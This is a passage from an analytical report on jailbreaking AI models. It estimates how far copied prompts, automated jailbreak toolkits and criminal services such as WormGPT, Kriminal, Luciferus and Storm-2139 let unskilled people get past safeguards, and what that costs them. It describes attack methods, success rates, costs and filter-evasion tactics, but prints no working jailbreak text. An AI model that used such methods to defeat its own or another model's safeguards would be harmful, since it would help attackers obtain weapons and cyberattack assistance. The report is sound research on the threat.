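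The trend over time comes from a single collection that ends in spring 2024, and it differs from what Shen and colleagues saw in 2023. The jailbreak prompts they collected grew longer from month to month, with peaks in the three months when OpenAI released updated models. That looks a lot like people adapting to new safeguards, though longer prompts were not clearly more effective.

Most people who typed toxic requests into these chatbots did not write anything that looked sophisticated. Creo and colleagues concede that experts might develop more complex jailbreaks that lay people then copy, and they worry about academics publishing such work. Their concern fits the pattern in Shen and colleagues' data, where a few persistent people supplied a disproportionate share of the jailbreaks that others could copy.

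### Pliny withholds a technique

The spread of jailbreaks then depends largely on what the most skilled jailbreakers choose to publish. One of the best known, who goes by Pliny the Liberator, usually makes new jailbreaks public. In August 2025, Pliny announced on X a jailbreak of OpenAI's new GPT-OSS models, just after their release. OpenAI had launched a $500,000 red-teaming challenge with the models, but Pliny published the findings instead of submitting them privately, according to Dataconomy's *new openai models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025).

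In July 2026 Pliny did the opposite, announcing a technique that supposedly worked on all the leading models but withholding it. Pliny's stated worry was "model bans", which had become realistic that summer. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reported in the week of 11 July that Washington had just lifted its restrictions on access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in that model within hours, and the same pattern had earlier forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. Anyone who published a powerful jailbreak at that time might cause everyone, including other jailbreakers, to lose access to the model.

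Novices couldn't copy the technique from the announcement, and outsiders couldn't test it. A technique that works on every leading model would be unusual, but the claim isn't absurd. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, 151 of 3,212 prompts (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on all twelve models compared. Another 215 hardly ever worked on any of them. The rest worked only some of the time or only on some of the models. Prompts that were reliable on one model carried over least well to models built on a different base model, the general-purpose model that a developer starts from before further training. The leading companies each build their own base models, so a jailbreak has to carry over between different base models to work on all of them.

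Withholding a technique keeps it from copiers only until somebody else finds it or something equally good. The Institute's quick success with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that this may not take specialists long. Secrecy also leaves developers unable to block a technique they have never seen. Private reporting avoids that problem when companies respond, but they often failed to respond to Fire and colleagues. A later section covers disclosure rules along with other defences.

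### From seeing a prompt to using it

A popular jailbreak may reach a very large audience, but many people who see the prompt never copy it, some who copy it never use it, and some who use it fail. Counts of members or views are therefore a poor guide to how many people copy a jailbreak, use it, or defeat a model's safeguards with it. One website in Shen and colleagues' study offered prompts through a browser extension with a million users, but only 25 of the 3,930 prompts the researchers collected from it were jailbreaks.

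Real chat logs give a better idea of how many people try jailbreaks. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to record the conversations. They logged about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, and used the number of addresses to estimate the number of users. Many of the jailbreaks in the logs were exact copies of prompts circulating online. Zhao and colleagues counted how often people used the seven most prominent ones, and considered a use successful if either of two automated filters flagged the model's reply as toxic.

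| Copied prompt | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Successful uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do Anything Now" | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 15.8% |
| The most-used prompt, for sexual content | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 61.8% |
| All seven together | 9,845 | At most 1,297 | At least 7.6 | 52% |

The last row adds up the figures for the seven prompts. Its number of users is a maximum because one person may have tried several prompts, so at most 0.6% of the service's users tried any of these famous jailbreaks. The share might be lower on a chatbot that bans people, because this service required no account and users couldn't lose one by trying a jailbreak.

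"Do Anything Now", the most famous prompt, attracted the most people but had the lowest success rate of the seven. The most-used prompt had less than half as many users, but they used it repeatedly. Counting only uses would therefore overstate its reach relative to "Do Anything Now".

The number of people who succeeded is even harder to estimate. "Do Anything Now" produced about 370 successful uses, so at most about 370 of its 531 users got a toxic reply, and the number could be much smaller if a few users account for most of the successes. Some of those people might have got the same reply by asking directly, so the prompt may have enabled even fewer people to get one.

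A toxic reply may also have little to do with serious misuse. One of the two filters sorted toxic messages by type, and 88.5% of the user messages it flagged were sexual. The logs show that copying worked for a small group of people who mostly wanted erotica. Calm, accurate instructions for a crime might not have triggered either filter, so the logs can't show how many people copied a jailbreak to get such instructions.

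## How well do packaged tools work, and against which models?

How much a program that tries many jailbreaks raises p1, the chance of success with a tool, depends mostly on the model. In July 2026, a toolkit built mainly from publicly known techniques found dozens of universal (reusable) jailbreaks for the best models of two leading companies, but none for the best models of two others. In this section, a novice is again someone without jailbreak skill.

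### Programs with a graphical interface

Companies that deploy a chatbot need to know whether its safeguards hold, but testing them by hand is tedious. *Jailbreaker* (Gupta, 2026) describes testers who paste prompts into a chatbot, save screenshots and later can't tell which prompt produced which answer. Trying each of ten requests with 20 techniques takes 200 runs.

Many of the programs that automate this work require coding, which excludes people who may know a great deal about the harm in question. *Demo* (Nguyen, 2025) presents ViolentUTF, a platform meant to include them. People who don't program, such as subject specialists, ethicists and compliance officers, can use its web interface to set up and run tests that draw on existing frameworks from Microsoft and Nvidia. Technical users get a command line and a programming interface. The platform also controls who can log in and records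 its use, which suits an organisation that has to account for its tests.

According to Nguyen, a large US government department's flagship AI product is already being tested with ViolentUTF. But the paper's worked example tests how well 21 models reason about why employees follow or break security rules, not whether the models can be jailbroken. The leading commercial models got about half the answers right. The paper has no figures on how often non-programmers got past a model's safeguards with ViolentUTF.

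The security company SpecterOps released Jailbreaker in June 2026 for defensive testers. From a dashboard, the user picks a model, types a request, and runs one jailbreak technique, a family of techniques or the whole collection. A second model can refine the attack between rounds, and a third can score the replies. The user can also send the request without a jailbreak to check whether the technique made a difference. The program stores every prompt, reply and score so testers can repeat the same test after changing the safeguards.

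Running a collection of jailbreaks from one screen would also appeal to an attacker who doesn't know which of them works. That attacker would still have to install the program, connect it to the models and pay to use them, so the program better suits people who are comfortable with software. Gupta gives no success rates either. The best figures come from a toolkit that FAR.AI built for its own tests.

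### FAR.AI's test of four leading models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) starts with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks. Of these, 23 are ways of framing a harmful request, and the rest support the framing, disguise the text or follow up on the model's first reply. Most came from published papers, code repositories and online communities. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said in a podcast interview about the results that hardly any of them works alone (The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*).

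The building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the team tested a sample. Software assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

The team also wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions reviewed by outside specialists, and half stated a harmful purpose more openly. The team first tried each combination on eight requests from a domain. If it succeeded on at least four, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on half of those, on all 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak for that domain if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%). Even with this filtering, the team sent several hundred thousand prompts, according to *Introducing the AI Security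 Leaderboard*.

A reply counted as a success only if three automated graders found that it helped with the request, stayed on the subject and contained the necessary harmful details. The graders did not check whether the answers were correct. When people checked 600 replies, they found that the graders had passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the toolkit probably found more universal jailbreaks than the team reported.

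| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

FAR.AI says expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold on some models. The difference per combination is even larger, because the expert chose only half as many combinations as the software, which chose at random. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%.

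But an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak. Someone choosing combinations at random would expect to test about 16 before finding one for Grok 4.5, and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert would need one or two. Expertise shortened the search, but a person without it could still have succeeded by running the software for longer. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the expert's choices and the random ones all failed.

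Those two models can still be jailbroken. The UK AI Security Institute jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking requests within hours, though Gleave thinks the strongest models take a determined expert weeks. The toolkit sent only fixed prompts and never adapted them after a refusal. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because searching against a live model costs much more, and they expect such attacks to do better against the strongest safeguards. So a program like theirs can replace jailbreaking skill against the weaker models, but it hasn't yet done so against the stronger ones.

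### Why biology was harder

Even the expert found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A likely reason is that their developers put stronger filters on this subject. When Timm and colleagues sent the 360 requests without any jailbreak, Google's systems blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before Gemini began to answer, but hardly any in the other four domains. SpaceXAI's systems blocked more than 80% of biology requests and 39% of chemical ones, but under 10% in the remaining domains.

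Defences other than early blocking can also work. OpenAI's systems let nearly all the chemical requests through to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the toolkit still found no universal jailbreak there.

The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.3, or easier. To explain why biology has stronger safeguards, Gleave points in The Cognitive Revolution to developers' early focus on it and to the year or so of work that good safeguards take. Dangerous questions are also easier to separate from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge has ordinary industrial uses. These explanations suggest that the other domains could catch up, though not automatically.

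A novice using the same tool on the same model could therefore have a good chance of getting help with explosives but almost no chance of getting help with a pathogen.

### What the $58 pays for

FAR.AI's technical report doesn't support its launch statement that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The team got that figure by dividing the roughly $3,700 it had spent on random combinations by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. A jailbreak had to work in only one domain to count, and none worked reliably in biology. A few worked in as many as four domains, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

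The launch statement also gives a figure of $24 for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5. This figure can be lower than $58 because it includes only spending on cyber requests. The $58 figure includes spending in all five domains but counts a jailbreak that works in several of them only once.

Averages like these may understate the success of an attacker who wants a single reliable jailbreak. If a model has one weak point, a search can turn up dozens of near-copies of the same attack, and each copy lowers the average. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate that adjusts for near-copies and assumes an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that proves reliable.

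| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 |
| Biological weapons | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

On this estimate, cyberattacks are the most expensive of the four domains where the search succeeded on Grok 4.5, though the $24 figure makes them look cheap. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro no longer costs less than $300 in any domain. An attacker who skipped the quick first test would pay more, up to $954 for Grok 4.5 and about $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are small sums for a criminal group. The order of the models is the same under every method the team tried.

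The figures above $14,000 are minimum costs inferred from searches that found no working combination. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, 1,000 random draws would all fail only about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 1,000 failures, one can therefore be fairly confident that the true share is below 0.3%, and the team converted limits of this kind into a minimum cost. The real cost might be far higher, or no combination in the toolkit might work at all. The minimum also applies only to people who search in this way, so it isn't evidence that an expert with another method would have to spend $14,000.

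All these sums cover only the charges for using the models, not the work of building the toolkit. The technical report lists 11 technical contributors, and outside specialists checked half of the requests. According to the launch statement, a person could find some of the building blocks in about 15 minutes with a web search. But the team adapted most of them before use, because it expected developers to have blocked widely circulated prompts. A novice who found the same material would still have to adapt it.

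FAR.AI measured the toolmaker's costs, which deter a lone attacker much more than a seller. Suppose a comparable toolkit takes $30,000 worth of skilled work (an invented figure). Few people would pay that for a single answer, but a seller with 1,000 customers could recover it by charging each of them $30, so a user's costs could be close to nothing. Customers wouldn't have to run the search either. They could type requests into a box that applies the finished jailbreak, which would work on at least three quarters of requests like those in the test until the developer blocked it.

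The costs also leave out account bans. A customer who sends thousands of prompts about weapons is likely to attract attention, and replacing banned accounts takes money and time. Gleave considers bans a weak obstacle for now because resellers offer a cheap way around them. For example, Anthropic doesn't allow people in China to open accounts, yet everyone Gleave knows there has one. But that anecdote is about ordinary customers, and resellers might be less willing to serve someone whose accounts keep getting banned for weapons requests.

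No novice took part in the tests. Timm and colleagues note that the dollar figures compare how hard the models are to jailbreak but don't give an actual price for attackers without their tools. A novice could probably operate a finished version with a good interface. It is much less clear whether a novice could set up the original, interpret its scores and repair it after a model update.

### Fifty attempts instead of one

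Software also helps with attacks that usually fail, because it can repeat them cheaply. The calculation is the same as for a list of copied techniques. With k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The company Gray Swan runs public red-teaming competitions and uses the attacks it collects to test new models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results from November 2026 for models newer than those on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The first column of figures below comes from the tracker, and the other two are calculated with the formula.

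| Model and subject | One attempt | Five attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical weapons | 1.4% | 7% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological weapons | 2.9% | 14% | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical weapons | 5.7% | 25% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological weapons | 6.2% | 27% | 96% |

A success rate of 1.4% per attempt gives an attacker roughly even odds of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. At three minutes each, 50 attempts take two and a half hours by hand. Most novices would probably give up long before the end, but a program can run all 50 automatically.

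Gray Swan labels these rates as the chance of a break, or successful jailbreak, "within one attempt". In its competitions, an attempt is a single message from a user, but the benchmark includes attacks that unfold over several messages, where an attempt could be a whole conversation. Fifty attempts might therefore mean 50 quick messages or 50 long exchanges, and the long exchanges would take far more effort without software.

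The rates also depend on the skill of the people who wrote the attacks. Gray Swan takes attacks from its competitions, so 1.4% is a better guide to a tool that packages experienced red-teamers' work than to attacks a novice would write.

The larger problem is again that the formula assumes attempts are independent, while a filter may detect the subject of a request however the user words it. In an extreme case with the same 1.4% average, 1.4% of requests would always succeed and the rest never would. The chance of success after fifty attempts at one request would then still be 1.4%, not 51%. Whenever requests differ in difficulty and nothing else changes, the formula overestimates the chance of success.

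Repeating a request without a jailbreak rarely worked in FAR.AI's tests. The team put each of its 360 requests to each of the four models ten times. Of the 1,440 pairs of model and request, only 17 produced even one harmful answer, and 15 of those were on Grok 4.5. A tool therefore has to vary its attacks for repetition to help.

Gray Swan's competition figures, which cover 26 models, support the same conclusion. In the competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If each message independently had a 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each, but only 1,179 people (26%) ever succeeded, averaging 133 successes each. Many people probably tried a few messages and left, which would partly explain why so few succeeded. Differences in skill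 and in the models they faced presumably explain the rest.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. A person or program that learns from each refusal may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, in which case the formula's answer is too low. The adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out work this way.

Bans limit k, the number of attempts. Suppose that every failed attempt carries a risk d of losing the account, and that the attacker continues until a success or a ban. The chance of succeeding first is

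p ÷ (p + d(1 − p))

If each attempt carries a 5% risk of a ban (an invented figure) and a 1.4% chance of success, the attacker has a 22% chance of succeeding before being banned, however many attempts the software could have made. If the chance of success per attempt is 5.7%, that figure rises to 55%. So even a modest risk of a ban removes much of the benefit of automation.

New accounts restore it, and an attacker who can go through four at these odds raises the 22% to about 63%. Bans therefore hinder a novice with one personal account much more than a service that buys accounts in bulk. A novice who runs an automated program through that one account may lose it very quickly.

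### Off-the-shelf attacks and open-weight models

A packaged tool is likely to rely on common techniques, so tests of those techniques are especially relevant to its users. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched one such test in December 2026 as part of its Safety Index, which combines it with four public evaluations. The test checks whether a model keeps refusing when the user applies common adversarial techniques (*Toward a safer future*, 2026).

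The overall score is a poor guide to p1 because it also measures whether models answer harmless requests, so a model can score low either for being easy to jailbreak or for refusing too much. The adversarial part is a better guide, but it covers only common methods for now. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated ones.

The index tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without separate safety filters, as an attacker would. A gap between the two groups may therefore come from the missing filters as much as from differences in training.

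Other results suggest that off-the-shelf attacks work very well when those filters are absent. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) found that software can choose among known jailbreaks for a non-expert user, with an average success rate as high as 97% across 15 open-weight models.

Sometimes the user doesn't need to choose among jailbreaks. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China, used a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked without changes. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported a similar weakness in another Chinese open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when the researchers asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when they added the same short text to each request.

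A novice still needs someone to supply the jailbreak text and explain how to use it. If that text already works 99.4% of the time, an elaborate program that searches for better jailbreaks could raise the success rate by at most 0.6 percentage points.

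## Who sells jailbreak services, and who uses them?

A paid jailbreak service helps more people get past safeguards only if some of its customers would have failed on their own. Criminals have sold such services since 2023, and investigators have learned a good deal about the sellers, prices and underlying models, but far less about the customers. Some may pay because they can't jailbreak a model themselves, others because they want to save time, stay anonymous or use an expensive model cheaply. In this section, "novice" means someone without jailbreak skill, and "low-skilled hacker" means someone who knows little about hacking.

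### The first services

For *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums from November 2022 to October 2023. They found 25 advertisements for 14 services that promised help with malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. The first advertisement appeared in April 2023, and most of the others followed that summer. They also found 198 chatbots with similar abilities on two ordinary websites where anyone can publish a chatbot.

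They then tried to obtain the 14 services. Two sellers gave them a free sample, and another grew suspicious and refused to sell. They paid ten others, of which seven sent a working copy and three sent nothing and were apparently frauds.

The sellers mostly repackaged other people's models. Three of the nine services the researchers obtained relied on jailbreak prompts. Five ran on models the researchers classed as uncensored, a label they also gave to some older OpenAI models.

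The best-known service, WormGPT, was one of those that took the researchers' money and delivered nothing. Other buyers complained on forums that the same had happened to them. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments made to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between July and September 2023, worth $28,325 in total. They present this as a sign of how lucrative the business could be, but at most 84 customers made those payments. The number of full subscribers was probably smaller, because 57 of the payments totaled only $1,542, or about $27 each, and a month's access cost €109.

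The product attracted a lot of attention, but these sales added at most 84 people to those who could get past safeguards, unless customers shared their access or paid through addresses that the researchers missed. That maximum assumes every customer was a novice.

The chatbots on ordinary websites reached a larger audience. On one of the two sites, they averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular chatbots of other kinds. But the researchers shortlisted chatbots with a classifier that detects text unsuitable for the workplace, and counted a chatbot as malicious if it gave one usable answer in three tries at a malicious request. Many of those uses may therefore have had nothing to do with hacking. In the chat logs described earlier, most people who copied a famous jailbreak seemed to want erotica.

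Lin and colleagues write that such services let people with limited technical skills produce complicated attacks. They tested the quality of the services' output, which is relevant to that claim, but did not study the buyers.

### Microsoft's lawsuit over Storm-2139

The closest case to a point-and-click jailbreak tool with identifiable users involves images. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over a scheme to make forbidden pictures with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, which Microsoft offers to approved customers through its cloud. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. A court unsealed the case in January 2025, and Microsoft named four defendants the following month, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint* (2025). Most of the details below are Microsoft's allegations, not a court's findings.

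Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group stole access keys from paying customers and built a program with a simple interface for using them. Microsoft argues that the interface let "less sophisticated bad actors" exploit stolen keys without writing code. The result was thousands of harmful images.

A person who wanted such images from Microsoft's service needed an approved account and had to get their request past filters that checked both the text and the picture. The stolen keys removed the need for an approved account. The program helped users get past the filters by trying to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting a request and by reporting when a filter had rejected one, so people could learn what got through. The suppliers also gave users detailed instructions, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025).

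Microsoft divides the group into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them at various prices, and users who made the pictures. The four named defendants, who live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, are creators or providers. The complaint also lists seven users without giving their real names. Four made harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. The other three, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, got into the service but do not seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules.

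Those three may simply have wanted to use an expensive image generator without paying for it, so users of these services don't necessarily want to defeat safeguards. Microsoft selected only seven users for its lawsuit, far too few to estimate how common this was. No one knows how many users there were in total. An email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one of the group's relay services had more than 3,500, but suspected members were sending such emails to blame each other, and the figure is unconfirmed.

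The complaint is good evidence that the toolmakers designed for people who couldn't write the software themselves. It doesn't establish that the seven users were such people, because Microsoft describes how they used the program but doesn't say whether they could have done the same things without it.

Some of them might also have found another way to make the same pictures. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reports that by early 2026 people were using Grok's image generator, with no specialist adaptation, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. A tool that defeats one company's filters adds few people to those who can make such images once another company's product makes similar ones on request.

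The court let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation. Members of the group then speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some posted the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft treats this reaction as evidence of a powerful deterrent. It suggests that the members were alarmed, but they could still start again under another name.

In February 2025, Microsoft was preparing to refer people to the police in several countries, and it had dropped its civil claims against a suspect in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's running list of its operations through June 2026, describes Storm-2139's service as dismantled. It mentions no arrests or final judgment in that case, though it reports arrests in one other case and prison sentences in another.

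### Three products from 2026

Security companies did most of the research on the newer services, and they sell protection against the threats they describe. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, for instance, ends with an advertisement for a report that gives readers six months to prepare. The companies' technical findings are fairly easy to trust because they often come from the services' code or advertisements, but their statements about who benefits deserve more caution.

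In *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, Maor (2026) of the network security company Cato Networks follows a Russian-speaking forum member called Trim. In March, Trim published a free tutorial on getting Claude to write malware, to earn the forum's trust. In June, Trim returned with a finished product, an automated scanner for finding weaknesses in websites. The user enters a web address and gets a polished report in under ten minutes. A jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 assesses the most serious weaknesses, the open-weight model GLM-5 writes the reports on how to exploit them, and 14 other scanning tools do much of the remaining work.

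Trim's customers don't need to know anything about jailbreaking, so in principle novices could use the product. But it is unclear how much the jailbroken model adds to the 14 scanning tools, and customers still have to know what to do with a report. Maor describes the platform as commercially deployed, but the evidence is an advertisement that offered free access to the first 50 testers and sought business partners. There are no sales figures and no information about who signed up. Trim, who wrote the tutorial and claimed to depend on these methods for a living, is the only person whose skill is well documented.

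Kriminal is a subscription chatbot marketed as an independent AI without restrictions. ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes (SiliconANGLE, *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak*, 2026), examined the code that the site sends to visitors' browsers and found Grok listed as the main model for all conversations. Kriminal adds a jailbreak prompt to each request, forwards it to the model and sells the answer. It also offers Claude for long documents, but the code doesn't show how the seller gets access to it.

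ThreatDown concludes that such services give anyone access to frontier AI "regardless of skill", for as little as $12.99 a month. The price supports the claim that they are affordable, but testing the claim about skill would require knowing how many customers couldn't have jailbroken Grok themselves. Grok was the easiest to jailbreak of the four leading models in FAR.AI's tests, and when safeguards are weak, a tool mostly saves its users effort.

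Kriminal also reports little use. In August, it claimed on its home page to have more than 2,300 active users and more than 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. The cheapest paid plan includes about 200 messages a month. If the figures are accurate, most of these people had barely tried the service, and many were probably on the free plan. But the seller may have invented the figures, in which case nobody outside knows how many users there are.

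The third product, Luciferus, appeared on a hacking forum in August as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The seller claims to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Sophos could not verify this and think, with low confidence, that the model is based on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

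The researchers asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple program that would give an attacker remote control of a computer. It supplied source code and an explanation in Russian, but they didn't run the code, so the test didn't show whether it works. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* nevertheless describes the service as lowering the technical barrier to cybercrime. Luciferus does remove the need for jailbreak skill, but a low-skilled hacker would still have to get the program running, deliver it to a victim and avoid detection.

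| Product | Model behind it | Price | Evidence about customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim's scanner | Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5 | Free for the first 50 testers | None |
| Kriminal | Mainly Grok | $12.99 to $99 a month | The seller's own count |
| Luciferus | Possibly Qwen | $22 to $75 a month | None |

Other sellers compete with these three. In 2025, criminals offered jailbroken versions of Grok and of a model from the French company Mistral, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, and somebody revived the WormGPT name. Ticong (2026), in *'MessiahGPT' AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*, describes another openly advertised service whose claims researchers could not confirm. Buyers have little basis for judging sellers, especially since many are new. Most of the sellers' accounts in *Malla* dated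 from after February 2023 and existed mainly to promote these services, and Trim and the seller of Luciferus had joined their forums only months before.

Some sellers offer only account access, without a jailbreak. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found people reselling access keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and their posts quickly attracted interest. Trim bought a Claude key from such a reseller for $4. Customers like Trim don't need help with jailbreaking and are paying for a cheap account that isn't in their name. Kriminal and similar services bundle the account with the jailbreak, so their sales figures can't show which one customers are paying for.

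### Models with nothing to jailbreak

The seller of Luciferus has a good commercial argument for using an uncensored model. A service built on jailbroken Claude may stop working whenever Anthropic changes its safeguards, while an uncensored model has no safeguards to restore. Markovic reports that Sophos also considers Luciferus more stable for this reason.

This holds only if the seller controls the model. Of the nine services that Lin and colleagues obtained in 2023, only four were still available in March 2024. Three of the other five relied on older OpenAI models and disappeared when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024. All three services that used jailbreak prompts were still online, although their jailbreaks may have become less effective. A downloaded model, by contrast, keeps working as long as someone has a computer to run it.

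The computer is a serious limitation. A model's parameters have to fit in memory, and the amount of memory they need is roughly

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

People who run uncensored models at home mostly use smaller ones, which tend to be less capable, because larger ones need too much memory. A model with 120 billion parameters needs about 240 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, a common setting. Compressing it to 4 bits reduces this to about 60 gigabytes, which is still more than most home computers have, and usually makes the model less accurate. A computer with 16 gigabytes free could hold at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits, and fewer in practice because the program also needs memory to run.

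Renting a bigger machine solves this. Trim's tutorial recommended, as a last resort, running an uncensored GLM-5 on a rented server with 320 gigabytes of memory, at $3 an hour. Ten hours would cost $30, comparable to a month of Luciferus, but running the server all month would cost about $2,160. A seller can split that cost among many subscribers, so services like Luciferus make economic sense even though the model itself may be free.

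An uncensored model also can't do more than the open-weight model it came from. Nobody outside Anthropic can make an uncensored copy of Claude Opus, because Anthropic doesn't publish its parameters. Trim's choices suggest that this difference in capability matters to people who can jailbreak. In the tutorial, Claude was the first choice, and open-weight models were substitutes for requests that Claude kept refusing. In the finished scanner, an open-weight model writes the reports on exploitation, possibly because Claude's safeguards are most likely to block that part.

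For tasks that a weaker model can do, an uncensored model is a good enough substitute. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from the security research group Cisco Talos, describes an attacker who gave up on a model that refused and switched to an uncensored one, which completed the task without question. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* adds that uncensored models are quite easy to find.

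A novice who wants a phishing email can have a free uncensored model write it without encountering any safeguards. A paid service therefore extends this ability only to people who can't or won't install such a model.

### What criminals tell each other

Criminologists and computer scientists who study underground forums are much less impressed by this market than the companies are. The most thorough sceptical study is by Hughes and colleagues at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and the universities of Edinburgh and Strathclyde. They used a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages spanning more than 15 years.

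The researchers describe two ways AI might change cybercrime. In the more dramatic one, a criminal buys a "gang in a box" that automates work now done by several specialised groups. In the milder one, which they call "vibercrime", chatbots that write code make it easier for beginners to start, but the business otherwise stays much the same. They found little evidence of widespread disruption of either kind, and they suggest that even the milder scenario may overstate what has happened so far.

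Skilled people were the main users of AI for programming. They used it much as other programmers do, to check for errors and look up routine code. Low-skilled hackers found little use for it, because they could already get ready-made scripts that worked. A chatbot's code may also need fixing, which is hard for someone who can't program.

This argument applies to demand for jailbreaks as well as their effects. A low-skilled hacker who can download a working script has little reason to pay for a jailbroken chatbot that might write a worse one. Such a buyer would compare the chatbot with everything else on the forum.

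Hughes and colleagues also think that people exaggerate the role of jailbroken models in teaching hacking. Beginners come to forums partly for company and status, and they value the people they learn from as well as the knowledge. That seems right about people who join forums, but it is less informative about those who never wanted to belong to a hacking community and now don't have to, since they may leave no trace in a collection of forum posts.

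Other research on forums also finds that branded criminal chatbots are not central to the market. ReliaQuest, a security company, reports that criminals increasingly manipulate mainstream models, jailbreak commercial ones or switch to uncensored ones, because this is cheaper, faster and more reliable than building their own. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that attackers mainly use AI to speed up routine tasks and have been slower than expected to adopt fully autonomous hacking. Both companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate the threat, which makes these modest findings a little more persuasive.

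Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* goes further, saying that the barrier to entry "has collapsed", but in the same passage it predicts that criminal AI will improve in 2026 without exploding. Both can be true only if the barrier was keeping few people out, or if something other than access to AI still holds them back. One possible reason is that the ready-made scripts Hughes and colleagues describe had lowered the barrier to many kinds of crime before chatbots arrived.

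Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, reports that Sophos found members of underground forums who were afraid of losing work to AI. If customers who used to hire a hacker now use a model instead, a jailbreak tool could add them to the people who can defeat safeguards. But these fears don't show that hackers have lost customers, and they may come from news coverage of AI.

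The Cambridge study appeared in March 2026, before the three products described above, and it covers the ordinary underground, not organised crime groups or governments. Models and tools have improved quickly since then, so its findings are better evidence about the first three years of jailbreak services than about the next year.

### What attackers do with the models

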